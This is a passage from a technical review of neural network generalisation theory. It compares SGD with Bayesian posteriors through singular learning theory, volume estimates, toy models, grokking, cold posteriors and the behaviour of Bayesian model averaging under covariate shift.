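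### Why the results on width are compatible

The findings on size look contradictory when placed side by side:

| Study | Task | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Telling two kinds of image apart | Random draws unchanged, SGD better | Random draws worse, SGD worse or unchanged |
| Alexander and colleagues | Recovering a low-rank matrix | Random draws fall to chance, gradient descent good | Random draws approach perfect, gradient descent good |

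Random draws can do well on images at any width but fail on matrices when the network is very wide. The difference comes from how the training and test data are related. In the matrix problem, the test measurements are unrelated to the training measurements, and a very wide random network's outputs on the two are independent. Fitting the training measurements then helps with the test measurements only if the draws favour low-rank matrices, and wide random draws don't. Two pictures of a 7, however, share many pixels, so a very wide random network gives them similar scores, and fitting one helps with the other. This is why even the infinitely wide Gaussian process had an error rate below 2% on MNIST.

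Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee is also compatible with the theorem of Alexander and colleagues, because it requires more data as the student gets wider. In the example with five teacher units, raising the student's width from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the requirement from about 42,000 examples to 291,000. The theorem keeps the number of examples fixed while the width grows without limit, so the guarantee eventually stops applying.

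For a similar reason, the zero-error theorem doesn't apply to their experiment. Its threshold for a wide two-layer factorisation of a five-by-five matrix is 26 measurements, and they used 15. With 25 independent measurements, simple algebra would already determine all the entries.

### Why depth helps in one case and hurts in the other

Depth changes which functions are common among random networks, and whether this helps generalisation depends on the function to be learned. In the matrix theorem, depth makes rank-one matrices common, and the true matrix has rank one. The theorem doesn't cover a true matrix of rank two, which would be very rare under a prior so concentrated on rank-one matrices.

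In the image experiments, greater depth made functions that fit the data rarer. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deep random networks compute more complex functions, but the functions could also be too simple for the task. They mention that random networks can lean towards giving the same answer for every input, and such a network never fits a training set that contains both classes. If depth strengthens that tendency, deep random networks would fit less often because their typical functions are too simple. The fraction of draws that fit is consistent with both explanations.

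The experimental design may also play a part. To make a network shallower, Peleg and Hein removed its largest remaining layer, so depth and the number of weights changed together. Alexander and colleagues note that the harmful effect of depth conflicts with extensive evidence that deeper networks generalise better, and suggest that confounding factors like this one may be responsible. Most of that evidence comes from networks trained on far more than 32 images, so the conflict is smaller than it seems. Buzaglo and colleagues add that depth might help on realistic tasks because a narrow network usually needs many layers to represent a complicated function. If a deep, narrow teacher network can produce the true labels, their guarantee applies to a deep student.

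### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Researchers can estimate how rare a large trained network is without drawing random networks until one matches it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights and move away in random directions. In each direction, they measure the distance at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region, weighted by the distribution from which initial weights are drawn. This weighted volume is the estimated probability that randomly drawn weights land in that region.

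They applied this to Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights. The estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 factors of ten for each weight. It may be this low partly because training had moved the weights far from their likely starting values.

Such estimates are difficult because a direction's contribution grows roughly as r^n, where r is its length and n is the number of weights. In the smallest network Scherlis and Belrose tested, which has 4,810 weights, a direction twice as long contributes about 10^1,448 times as much. A sample of random directions almost always misses the longest ones, so the estimate is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, using slope information that the Adam optimiser already stores. This raised their estimates considerably, but they say it is still unclear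 how close the estimates are to the true values.

One test of the volume hypothesis compared two versions of an image network with 3.4 million weights, both trained on CIFAR10. One version was "poisoned" with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of "poison" images. Both versions fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume by the end of training. Its volume had been larger earlier in training, but fell below that of the normal network at around step 30,000, when the loss on the validation images and the loss on the poison images also began to diverge strongly.

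This agrees with the volume hypothesis but tests only part of it. The hypothesis compares the total volume of all good solutions with that of all bad ones, while the experiment measures the region around one solution of each kind. If there are many more bad solutions than good ones, they could fill more volume in total even though each has a smaller region. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a similar effect in tanh networks with large weights, where each complex function had a low probability but complex functions together made up most of the total.

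Scherlis and Belrose think that the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. They favour a weaker version, in which training reaches each low-loss region about as often as you would expect from its volume but doesn't sample fairly within it. To test this, they propose measuring the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, since that volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour.

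## Does SGD end up where the Bayesian posterior puts its mass?

Singular learning theory predicts that, given enough data, the posterior concentrates around degenerate solutions. Researchers often extend this prediction to networks trained with SGD, which never computes a posterior. Even if the theorems about the posterior are correct, SGD could end up elsewhere because of its noise, fixed data set, limited running time, or loss function. Some theorists have tried to account for these differences mathematically. Others have measured the learning coefficient during training to see whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner.

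### Noise that is uneven and can vanish

Langevin dynamics has equally strong noise in every direction, and its long-run distribution is a posterior. SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which changes the long-run distribution.

Suppose the loss is ½(100x² + y²). Under Langevin dynamics, the variance of each weight is the temperature divided by the curvature, so the weights spread ten times as far along y as along x. Near a solution, the variance of SGD's noise is often roughly proportional to the curvature. The noise variance is then 100 times as large along x as along y, which cancels the effect of the higher curvature, and the weights spread equally far in both directions.

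In 2017 Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei showed how to tune SGD so that its long-run distribution approximates a posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that this analysis requires bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks generally don't have. In 2018 Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto argued that uneven noise makes SGD favour the minima of a function other than the loss, and that the weights can keep looping instead of settling.

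The noise also vanishes once a network fits every example exactly, so SGD stays at any exact fit it reaches. It therefore has no single long-run distribution, and where it ends depends on where it starts, as in the two-weight model, whereas the posterior doesn't depend on a starting point.

Fresh noise on the labels keeps the weights moving but doesn't spread them out like a posterior. Wu and co-authors (2024) studied symmetries, such as the rescaling in the product model, that let the weights move in some direction without changing the loss. They proved that gradient noise pushes the weights along that direction to the same point wherever they start. In the product model, the two weights are equal in size at this point, whereas posterior draws spread along the whole curve of solutions.

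### Data set size is not training time

The free energy formula predicts transitions that happen as the number of examples grows, but in ordinary training that number is fixed and only the number of steps grows. With the earlier solutions A and B and 10,000 examples, the posterior favours B by a factor of about e^62, however long training lasts. The formula therefore doesn't predict that a training run will visit A first and B later, even though such a run looks like a Bayesian learner receiving more data.

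SGD most closely resembles Bayesian inference in single-pass training, where every step uses new examples. Even then, SGD's weights depend on the starting point and on the order of the examples, while the posterior is the same for any order.

### Solutions that no fast algorithm can find

The posterior gives weight to every solution, however hard it is to find, but SGD has to reach one in a reasonable number of steps. This difference is decisive for the pseudorandom functions studied in cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no fast algorithm can tell the outputs from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

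Suppose the training labels come from a function of this kind with one-bit outputs. After only 150 examples, a Bayesian learner that considers all 2^128 keys will almost certainly predict every new label correctly. Each wrong key gives the right label about half the time, so the expected number of wrong keys that still fit all 150 examples is 2^(−22), or about one in four million.

A network can also compute the function, with the key built into its weights. Suppose this requires 100,000 weights to be exactly right, each with 16 possible values. By the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues, with about 2.8 million examples, nearly every network that guess and check returns will have an error below 10%. But guess and check could take about 10^120,000 draws to return one.

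SGD cannot find such a network in any reasonable time. If quick training gave better predictions than chance, anyone could distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses by training a network on those outputs and checking its predictions. SGD may fit the labels by memorising them, as it does with random labels, but its predictions on new inputs will be no better than guesses. SGD therefore ends at a different function from the one where the posterior puts its mass, even with the same architecture and data.

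Ordinary data are not encrypted, so this argument shows only that SGD and the Bayesian posterior cannot agree on every task. Gradient descent also struggles with some problems that other fast algorithms solve, such as parity, where the label indicates whether an odd number of certain inputs equal 1. If 20 of 100 inputs matter, there are about 2^69 possible sets, so a Bayesian learner that considers all of them needs only about 80 examples. With a few more examples, simple algebra finds the right set quickly. The slope of the loss gives gradient descent almost no information about which set is right, because a nearly correct set predicts the label no better than any other wrong one.

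SGD learns some complicated functions much faster if learning a simpler part of the function already improves the fit to the data, because it can learn that part first and build on it. What SGD learns early therefore affects what it can learn later, whereas the posterior does not depend on any order of learning.

### The training loss has its own solutions

The learning coefficient in Watanabe's theorem describes the population loss, the expected loss on new data. SGD follows gradients of the training loss, which usually has many more solutions. In the two-weight model, suppose the true weights are (1, 2) and new inputs vary in both directions. The population loss then has a single minimum, with a learning coefficient of 1. The training loss on the one example is zero along a line, with a coefficient of ½.

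In a large network with squared-error loss, one output and far more weights than examples, the training loss has a learning coefficient of n/2 at a typical exact fit, because each of the n training examples restricts the weights in one new direction. The coefficient is the same whether the network predicts well or has merely memorised its data, and is lower only where some of the restrictions overlap. The theorem's guarantee about expected error therefore doesn't apply to a low coefficient on the training loss.

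Larsson studies Langevin dynamics on a fixed training loss and lists the connection to the population loss as an open problem. His results also require the loss to be analytic, and he writes that networks with non-analytic activation functions, such as ReLU, would need a separate theory.

### Langevin dynamics where valleys cross

The loss x⁴y², on which Langevin dynamics moves the weights to the more degenerate axis, belongs to a family that Larsson works out:

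V = x^(2a) · y^(2b)

where a and b are positive whole numbers. Langevin dynamics multiplies the slope of V by a large number β and adds noise of fixed strength.

Suppose the weights start on the x-axis, away from the origin. The steep walls of the valley keep y close to zero, and y fluctuates much faster than x moves, so y settles into the distribution e^(−βV) while x is nearly constant. The average of βV in this distribution is 1/(2b). This average equals the learning coefficient of the x-axis, and the standard estimator of the coefficient relies on this equality.

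The force along the axis is −β times the slope of V in x, which equals −(2a/x) × βV. Putting in the average of βV gives

force on x ≈ −(a/b) / x

The pull grows without limit as the weights approach the origin, and what happens there depends on a and b:

- If a is larger than b, as in x⁴y², the weights end up on the y-axis, which has the lower learning coefficient, 1/(2a). The pull towards the origin is weaker there, so they can pass through it repeatedly without getting stuck.
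- If a equals b, the two axes have the same coefficient. The origin has that coefficient too but a higher multiplicity, which makes it more degenerate. The weights reach it and stop.

Larsson's general theorem, which sorts solutions by learning coefficient and multiplicity, suggests that the weights end up at the most degenerate solutions they can reach by moving continuously through the set of solutions. The posterior's mass, however, can concentrate at a solution that no path of solutions connects to the starting point.

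Larsson doesn't prove convergence, or that the motions within different types of solution join into a single process. He also leaves open whether the result extends to near-solutions, where many training runs stop. The result still holds with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. It shows a real preference for degeneracy, since the loss is the same throughout, but only for Langevin dynamics.

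### The same valleys with SGD's noise

SGD's noise can change where training ends up, even on the same loss landscape. Suppose a model outputs g·z, where z is a random input with variance 1 and g is a function of the weights, and the true output is zero plus label noise of variance σ². At a solution, where g = 0, the gradient for one example is the label noise times −z times the slope of g. The variance of this gradient in any direction is σ² times the curvature of the average loss, so SGD has no noise in flat directions. Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, derives a relation of this kind for models that are analytic in their weights and linear in their inputs.

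If g = x²y, the average loss is ½x⁴y², which is an example of Larsson's loss apart from the factor of ½. Along the x-axis, the loss curves upward in the y direction, so SGD's noise pushes the weights off the axis, and training returns them slightly closer to the origin. For small steps, this pull towards the origin is proportional to x³, so it weakens near the origin instead of growing, and each halving of the distance takes four times as long as the one before. Under Langevin dynamics, each halving of the distance cuts the expected remaining time to a quarter.

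If g = x²y², the gradient of g is zero on both axes, so SGD has no noise at any solution and stays at the first one it reaches, while Langevin dynamics continues to the origin.

In Corlouer's simulations, the posterior concentrated at the most degenerate point in both landscapes, but SGD behaved differently in each. When the valley was curved in one direction, SGD zigzagged towards that point and slowed down as it approached. When the valley had no curvature in any direction, SGD got stuck on the way, although no barrier separated it from the point.

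In landscapes with one weight and two minima, SGD escaped from an ordinary minimum to a degenerate one if the step size was large enough and the ordinary minimum was sharp enough. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped to the more degenerate one, even with momentum.

Both minima had the same loss, so the escapes are evidence that SGD favors one over the other. But the escapes depended mainly on sharpness and step size, and the preference disappeared when both minima were flat to second order. In these examples, SGD moves away from sharp solutions rather than toward the lowest learning coefficient. The examples have only one or two weights, so they can't show how often a large network would get stuck.

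### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Late in training, the weights of real networks trained with SGD often move more slowly than they would under ordinary diffusion, in which the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker model this movement as a fluid seeping through porous rock, in which the pores are regions of low loss.

Their model uses the local learning coefficient λ to describe the volume of these regions. A second number, the spectral dimension d, describes how quickly SGD explores them: the volume visited by time t grows as t^(d/2). Together they give

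distance moved ∝ t^(d/(2λ)) and D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

where D is the effective strength of the noise and ξ is the length scale at which one looks at the weights. If D is nearly constant within a region and SGD settles there, its long-run distribution is proportional to e^(−L/D), where L is the average training loss.

The likelihood of m examples is e^(−mL), so raising SGD's distribution to the power mD gives the likelihood, and multiplying that by the prior gives the posterior. In this sense, SGD samples a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on degeneracy and on how easily SGD can move around. On this account, SGD can concentrate more heavily than the posterior in some areas because it cannot reasonably reach others.

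Power laws fitted the movement of the weights well. For a language model with a million parameters, λ was 32 and d was 21.4, so the distance grew as t^0.33, and moving twice as far took about eight times as long, compared with four times in ordinary diffusion. For the image network ResNet-18, the exponent was only 0.004, so a thousand times as many steps would move the weights about 3% further.

These fits are a weaker test of the theory than they seem, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d from the fitted power law itself, which makes the formula for distance hold automatically. With d calculated this way, their theorem that d cannot exceed λ means only that the weights move no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

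Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the link to the posterior by training many identical networks to separate two crescents of points and sorting the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than an approximate posterior did. After the correction for temperature, the two distributions almost agreed. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker had chosen ξ by comparing the predicted SGD distribution with the observed one, so the agreement is not an independent test of the prediction.

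The choice of ξ can reverse the effect of degeneracy. If λ/d rises from 1 to 1.5, D falls from 1 to 0.5 when ξ is 2, but rises from 1 to 2 when ξ is 0.5, the value they used. SGD's solutions also tended to have low learning coefficients. On its own, this is only a correlation, because low values may be the most common among the solutions SGD can reach.

The derivation assumes large batches and treats the uneven noise late in training as a single number, which removes much of the problem the derivation was meant to solve. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to plain SGD and to a steady state "if it exists". They also say their result explains the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and the posterior. However, those networks stopped training as soon as they classified every training image correctly, and nothing suggests that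 they had reached a steady state.

### Polygons in a toy model

In a small enough network, researchers can follow Bayesian learning and SGD side by side. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, used a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. In each example only one input is nonzero. The weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and at many of the points where the loss has zero slope, the longer arrows form a regular polygon. Three of these points have the following values:

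| Arrangement | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five arrows | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Five arrows and one positive offset | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Six arrows | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

In a five-arrow solution, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its offset can still vary without changing the loss. A six-arrow solution fixes all three, so its coefficient is 3/2 higher.

The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from five arrows to six at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work at moderate sample sizes in a small model.

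They then ran SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a high-loss arrangement of four arrows, and another 400 started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. In both sets, the loss stayed on plateaus and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus matched the known arrangements, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated learning coefficient, a pattern they call opposing staircases.

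But SGD never switched from five arrows to six. Some runs instead went from five arrows to five arrows with a positive offset, which is not where the posterior puts its mass. The offset arrangement has the same learning coefficient as six arrows but a higher loss, so the leading terms of the free energy favour six arrows over it at every sample size.

Chen and colleagues say the two kinds of transition need not be related, since two regions may be far apart or have a high barrier between them. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every transition during training corresponds to a transition of the posterior at some sample size. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

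The staircases show a correlation between loss and coefficient, but they aren't evidence that SGD is biased towards low coefficients. Training lowers the loss, and in this model lower-loss arrangements tend to have higher coefficients. The runs that began near a four-arrow arrangement also started where the loss was high and the coefficient low. Gradient descent on matrix factorisation adds components one at a time for reasons unrelated to a posterior, and this too should make the coefficient rise as the loss falls. A test for the bias would compare how often SGD reaches each of two solutions that have equal loss but different coefficients and are both easy to reach.

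### Stages in transformers and game-playing agents

Measurements on larger models follow the same pattern. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient throughout the training of small transformer language models. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes in the estimate corresponded to new language abilities emerging. The estimates may therefore help to locate stages of training, but they don't show that SGD reached one solution rather than another because of its degeneracy.

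Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible one. They proved a version of the free energy formula for a generalised posterior over the agent's weights, then trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

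The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability. Later it took a fixed route to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. The regret fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose at each change. The theory predicted this order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. But the agent was again improving on its training objective, so it could have learned the early policies even if their low coefficients had no influence. Elliott and colleagues say that the link between the Bayesian theory and stages of SGD training in transformers is conjectural.

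### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts new data badly for a long time before suddenly improving. The training loss is close to zero for most of this period, so grokking allows something closer to a comparison at equal loss. Cullen and colleagues studied addition modulo 53 with a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs. They trained it from 100 random starts and estimated the learning coefficient from the training data alone.

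The estimated learning coefficient peaked while the network was still predicting badly, then fell as the network's accuracy on new examples increased. The average curvature of the loss peaked at about the same time. But after grokking, the curvature began to rise while the estimated coefficient kept falling, so the estimate was not just another measure of sharpness.

They interpret the fall as a move from a memorising solution to a more degenerate one that generalises. The measurements are consistent with this, but their formulas don't establish it. For 1,024 hidden units, the formula for memorising solutions gives a coefficient of at most about 27,000, and the formula for generalising solutions gives about 81,000. The two are not directly comparable, because the first treats the hidden weights as frozen. The second would also be lower if the network used only a few distinct units, but in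 the experiments the final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden units.

These runs used weight decay, which favours small weights regardless of the noise. Removing unneeded weights tends to lower the learning coefficient, so the fall may come from this explicit penalty rather than an implicit preference. This experiment therefore also shows only a correlation, though a more informative one than the staircases because the training accuracy hardly changed.

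Cullen and colleagues don't equate training time with sample size, and they say that a full theoretical connection between the posterior and SGD is still missing. Grokking also doesn't fit the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis well. If the second solution has a lower coefficient and no higher loss, the leading terms of the free energy favour it at every sample size, so the posterior has no transition corresponding to the one in training.

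### Different optimisers

Comparing optimisers can show whether training affects how degenerate the solution is. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) examines directions in weight space that a trained network has stopped using. For each direction, Shirodkar measured how slowly the model's predictions begin to change as the weights move along it. This gives the direction's order, a whole number k, and the direction's learning coefficient is 1/(2k).

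Shirodkar trained small networks with SGD, Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, using a version of ReLU that squares its output. All four gave an order of about 3, the value expected for this activation function, so each direction had a coefficient of about 1/6. SGD, Adam and AdamW produced fully dead units, whose incoming and outgoing weights had both shrunk to almost nothing, but RMSProp spread the unused direction across several units. When he added noise to the targets, SGD and Adam still produced dead units, while AdamW stopped doing so at the lowest noise level.

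On this evidence, the architecture determines how degenerate an unused direction is, and the optimiser influences whether that direction takes the form of a dead unit. As in the grokking experiment, weight decay helped to remove unused units. Shirodkar used only three random starts per optimiser and did not compare the total learning coefficient between optimisers, so the results show that optimisers differ, but not that any of them tends to reach solutions with a lower coefficient.

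A stronger test of the staircases would measure the learning coefficient while training the same network on the same data with SGD, which learns features one after another, and with Muon, which learns them together. Dragutinović and colleagues did not measure the coefficient. The posterior is the same in both cases, so if the coefficient rises in steps under SGD and all at once under Muon, the steps come from the optimiser.

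## How Bayesian neural networks predict compared with trained ones

Guess and check works only on tiny tasks. For larger networks, researchers sample the posterior with methods that move through weight space and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. These networks have finite width, so their features can adapt to the data, whereas the features in the Gaussian-process approximation cannot. The likelihood is usually the probability that the network assigns to the training labels, so confident correct answers raise it more than barely correct ones.

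Most studies average the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. The fair comparison is with a deep ensemble, which combines the predictions of networks trained separately from different random initializations.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from tempered posteriors of the form

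p_T(w | S) ∝ [P(S | w) × prior(w)]^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. At T = 0.1, it is the posterior Bayes' rule would give if every training example appeared ten times and a Gaussian prior had a tenth of its variance. As T approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the weights with the highest posterior density, which also minimize the objective used in ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

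Temperature matters because it affects how far the training loss of a posterior draw is above the minimum. For a typical draw, the total loss is roughly λT above the minimum, where λ is the learning coefficient. The standard estimator of λ is based on this relation. With λ = 5,000 and 50,000 examples, the excess loss per example is 0.1 at T = 1 and 0.001 at T = 0.01.

Wenzel and colleagues used Langevin dynamics with momentum and small batches to sample a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR10. At temperature T = 1, the average of 27 sampled networks got about 88% of test images right, while a single network trained with SGD got 92.2%. The averages improved markedly below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 they beat both the T = 1 average and the single trained network. Wenzel and colleagues called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect.

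They found the same effect in a network that classifies IMDB film reviews, where the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The SGD baseline had an advantage there, because they reported its best test score from any epoch.

The ordinary posterior average is the best predictor when the model's assumptions are correct, so if cooling the posterior improves predictions, the model, the prior or the sampling is wrong.

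### Very long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached the opposite conclusion about T = 1 using a more accurate sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the total training loss plus a penalty for weights that are improbable under the prior. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its frictionless motion, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors.

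Each step of the sampler needs a gradient over the whole training set. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10, each draw took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. The full run of three chains took as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD.

All methods used the same 40,960 training images, without the usual data augmentation (adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images). The deep ensemble had 50 members. "Corrupted" means test images with added noise, blur and similar damage. The last column is the share of clean test images on which a method gives the same answer as HMC.

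| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC average | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Langevin average, small batches | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

On clean images, the HMC average beats one trained network by 6.2 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from averaging, since a deep ensemble of SGD-trained networks gains 5.1 points. The ensemble also agrees with HMC as often as the Langevin sampler does, and nearly as often as HMC agrees with itself. On this task, the ensemble and the posterior average therefore make similar predictions, even in a network that can learn features.

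HMC is still not the most accurate method in practice. Wenzel and colleagues trained a single, similar ResNet-20 with data augmentation on all 50,000 images, and it scored higher than the HMC average.

The weight prior made little difference. HMC beat SGD on both CIFAR10 and the film reviews at every prior variance that Izmailov and colleagues tried. On the reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. The researchers concluded that the architecture affects which functions are probable more than the weight prior does, as the architecture view would predict.

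Nobody can prove that a chain has covered the whole posterior. The chains' predictions agreed well, with 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR10 passing a standard test of agreement, but the distributions of some individual weights clearly differed between chains.

### Testing the explanations

Wenzel and colleagues had already looked for errors in their sampling. They checked the simulated momentum, whose correct distribution is known, and found 98.9% of the readings in a range that should hold 99%. Cooling helped at every batch size from 32 to 256. Extrapolating to infinitely many draws lowered the test loss at T = 1 only from about 0.36 to 0.34, too little to close the gap. On artificial data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed with HMC, and T = 1 was best. However, those networks had at most three layers of ten units, so this is weak evidence that the sampler is accurate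 on a ResNet.

For the film reviews, inaccurate sampling remains a plausible cause. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, whereas the original paper reported 81%. With HMC, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried.

On CIFAR10 they did reproduce the effect, and by changing one part of the setup at a time they traced it to data augmentation. The table gives test accuracy with the original sampler. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using the other images in the batch, while filter response normalisation uses only the image itself.

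| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling improves predictions with data augmentation but worsens them without it. This is likely because the likelihood counts each image only once, although its altered copies carry extra information about which functions are right, and cooling makes up for the undercounting. Wenzel and colleagues reported that cooling still helped a ResNet trained without augmentation, but they called the experiment slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues interpreted the same results as showing near-optimal performance without cooling (T = 1).

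Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that lowering the temperature improves predictions because of how people build data sets. Curators often keep an image only if several people agree on its label, so the label is more reliable than one person's answer. Suppose one network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5. A single vote for "cat" favours the first network by a factor of 1.6, but five agreeing votes favour it by 1.6^5, or about 10. A likelihood that counts the label once gives only the factor of 1.6. Setting the likelihood's temperature to 0.2 raises it to the fifth power, which gives the factor of 10.

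Lorenzo Noci and colleagues tested this idea in the same year. In a controlled experiment, they produced a cold posterior effect by curating data more and more strictly, but they did not find one in a real curated data set. They also found that augmentation was sufficient for the effect but not necessary.

The remaining possible explanation is the prior. Wenzel and colleagues sampled ResNet-20s from their prior and found that each one assigned nearly all CIFAR10 images to the same few classes. They took this as a sign of a poor prior, although one would also expect it from a strong simplicity bias, because a constant function is very simple. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, and in fully connected networks the effect grew with width and depth. These results suggest that the prior is at fault but do not show how to fix it.

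The cold posterior effect may have several causes. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports it in Bayesian Q-learning, where an agent learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Colder posteriors gave better scores on a set of simplified Atari games. The training targets come from the agent's own experience, so curated labels can't explain the effect there. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 argument that the effect depends on the architecture and persists in some models without data augmentation.

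### One draw against one trained network

Averaging the predictions of networks sampled with HMC works well on clean images, even though the sampled networks are individually worse than trained ones. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the weaker individual performance to training loss, which at T = 1 is clearly higher for the samples than for SGD solutions, and averaging compensates for it.

Without averaging over draws, a Bayesian neural network can predict much less accurately than one trained with SGD. In one experiment, a small fully connected network was trained on MNIST and tested on images with strong random noise added. SGD still classified nearly 60% of them correctly, but a single HMC draw classified only about 20% correctly. All the methods had similar accuracy on the original images. At temperature T = 0.001, where draws have a much lower training loss, HMC matched SGD on the noisy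 images as well.

This agrees with the tiny image tasks, where well-initialised SGD found better networks than guess and check. Using a likelihood based on the loss did not close the gap in these experiments. One could have suspected that it would, because the likelihood in the image tasks did not depend on how confident a network was.

But posterior sampling doesn't seem to lead the weights away from good solutions. Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD. The final network was as accurate as one trained with SGD throughout. So SGD can reach a good network from a posterior sample at T = 1, even when the sample predicts less well than that network.

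### Averages on shifted data

In the HMC table, the most accurate sampler does worst on corrupted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs. In the most striking case, on coarsely pixelated CIFAR10 images, a ResNet-20 sampled with HMC scored 44% and a single trained network scored 69%, although HMC was over five points better on clean images.

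Their explanation starts with pixels near the edge of MNIST images that are black (value zero) in every training image. The weights on these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so the training data don't affect them and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each draw from the posterior therefore gives them random values. When noise makes those pixels nonzero in a test image, the random weights pass it to the rest of the network. In contrast, training with a penalty on large weights shrinks these weights towards zero, so the noise has little effect on the trained network.

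In a linear model, averaging would cancel this randomness. In the two-weight example, the training input (1, 2) doesn't constrain the weights in the direction (2, −1). On the new input (2, −1), predictions from single posterior draws have a standard deviation of 2.2, but their average is 0, the same as the prediction of gradient descent from zero. In a nonlinear network, the errors don't cancel. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a signal of 1 from ordinary pixels, and a normally black pixel takes the value 3. With a standard Gaussian weight w on that pixel, the unit's output is the larger of 0 and 1 + 3w, which averages 1.76, whereas in the trained network w = 0 and the output is 1.

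The same thing happens whenever the training inputs all satisfy a linear equation. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the difference between their weights has no effect on predictions for the training data, so it stays random in the posterior. Noise at test time makes the pixels differ, and the random difference in weights then affects the predictions.

In this account, the explicit penalty protects against this failure, so the failure is not evidence for a helpful implicit bias in SGD. A weight on a pixel that is always black has zero gradient, so SGD without a penalty would leave it at its random starting value.

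Cooling is only a partial remedy. It also narrows the prior, making the unused weights ten times smaller at T = 0.01, and accuracy under noise improved. But accuracy under other corruptions, such as changes in brightness, got worse on MNIST, and the average over all corruptions hardly changed. A prior that makes first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs don't vary addresses the problem more directly, and Izmailov and colleagues report that it improved predictions on shifted data.

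### Why the marginal likelihood can pick the wrong model

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is a Bayesian score for comparing models. It is the total probability that a model gives to the training labels, which is P(S) under a fit-or-fail likelihood. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that this score balances fit against complexity. A rigid model can't produce the labels, and a very flexible one spreads its probability over too many other labellings.

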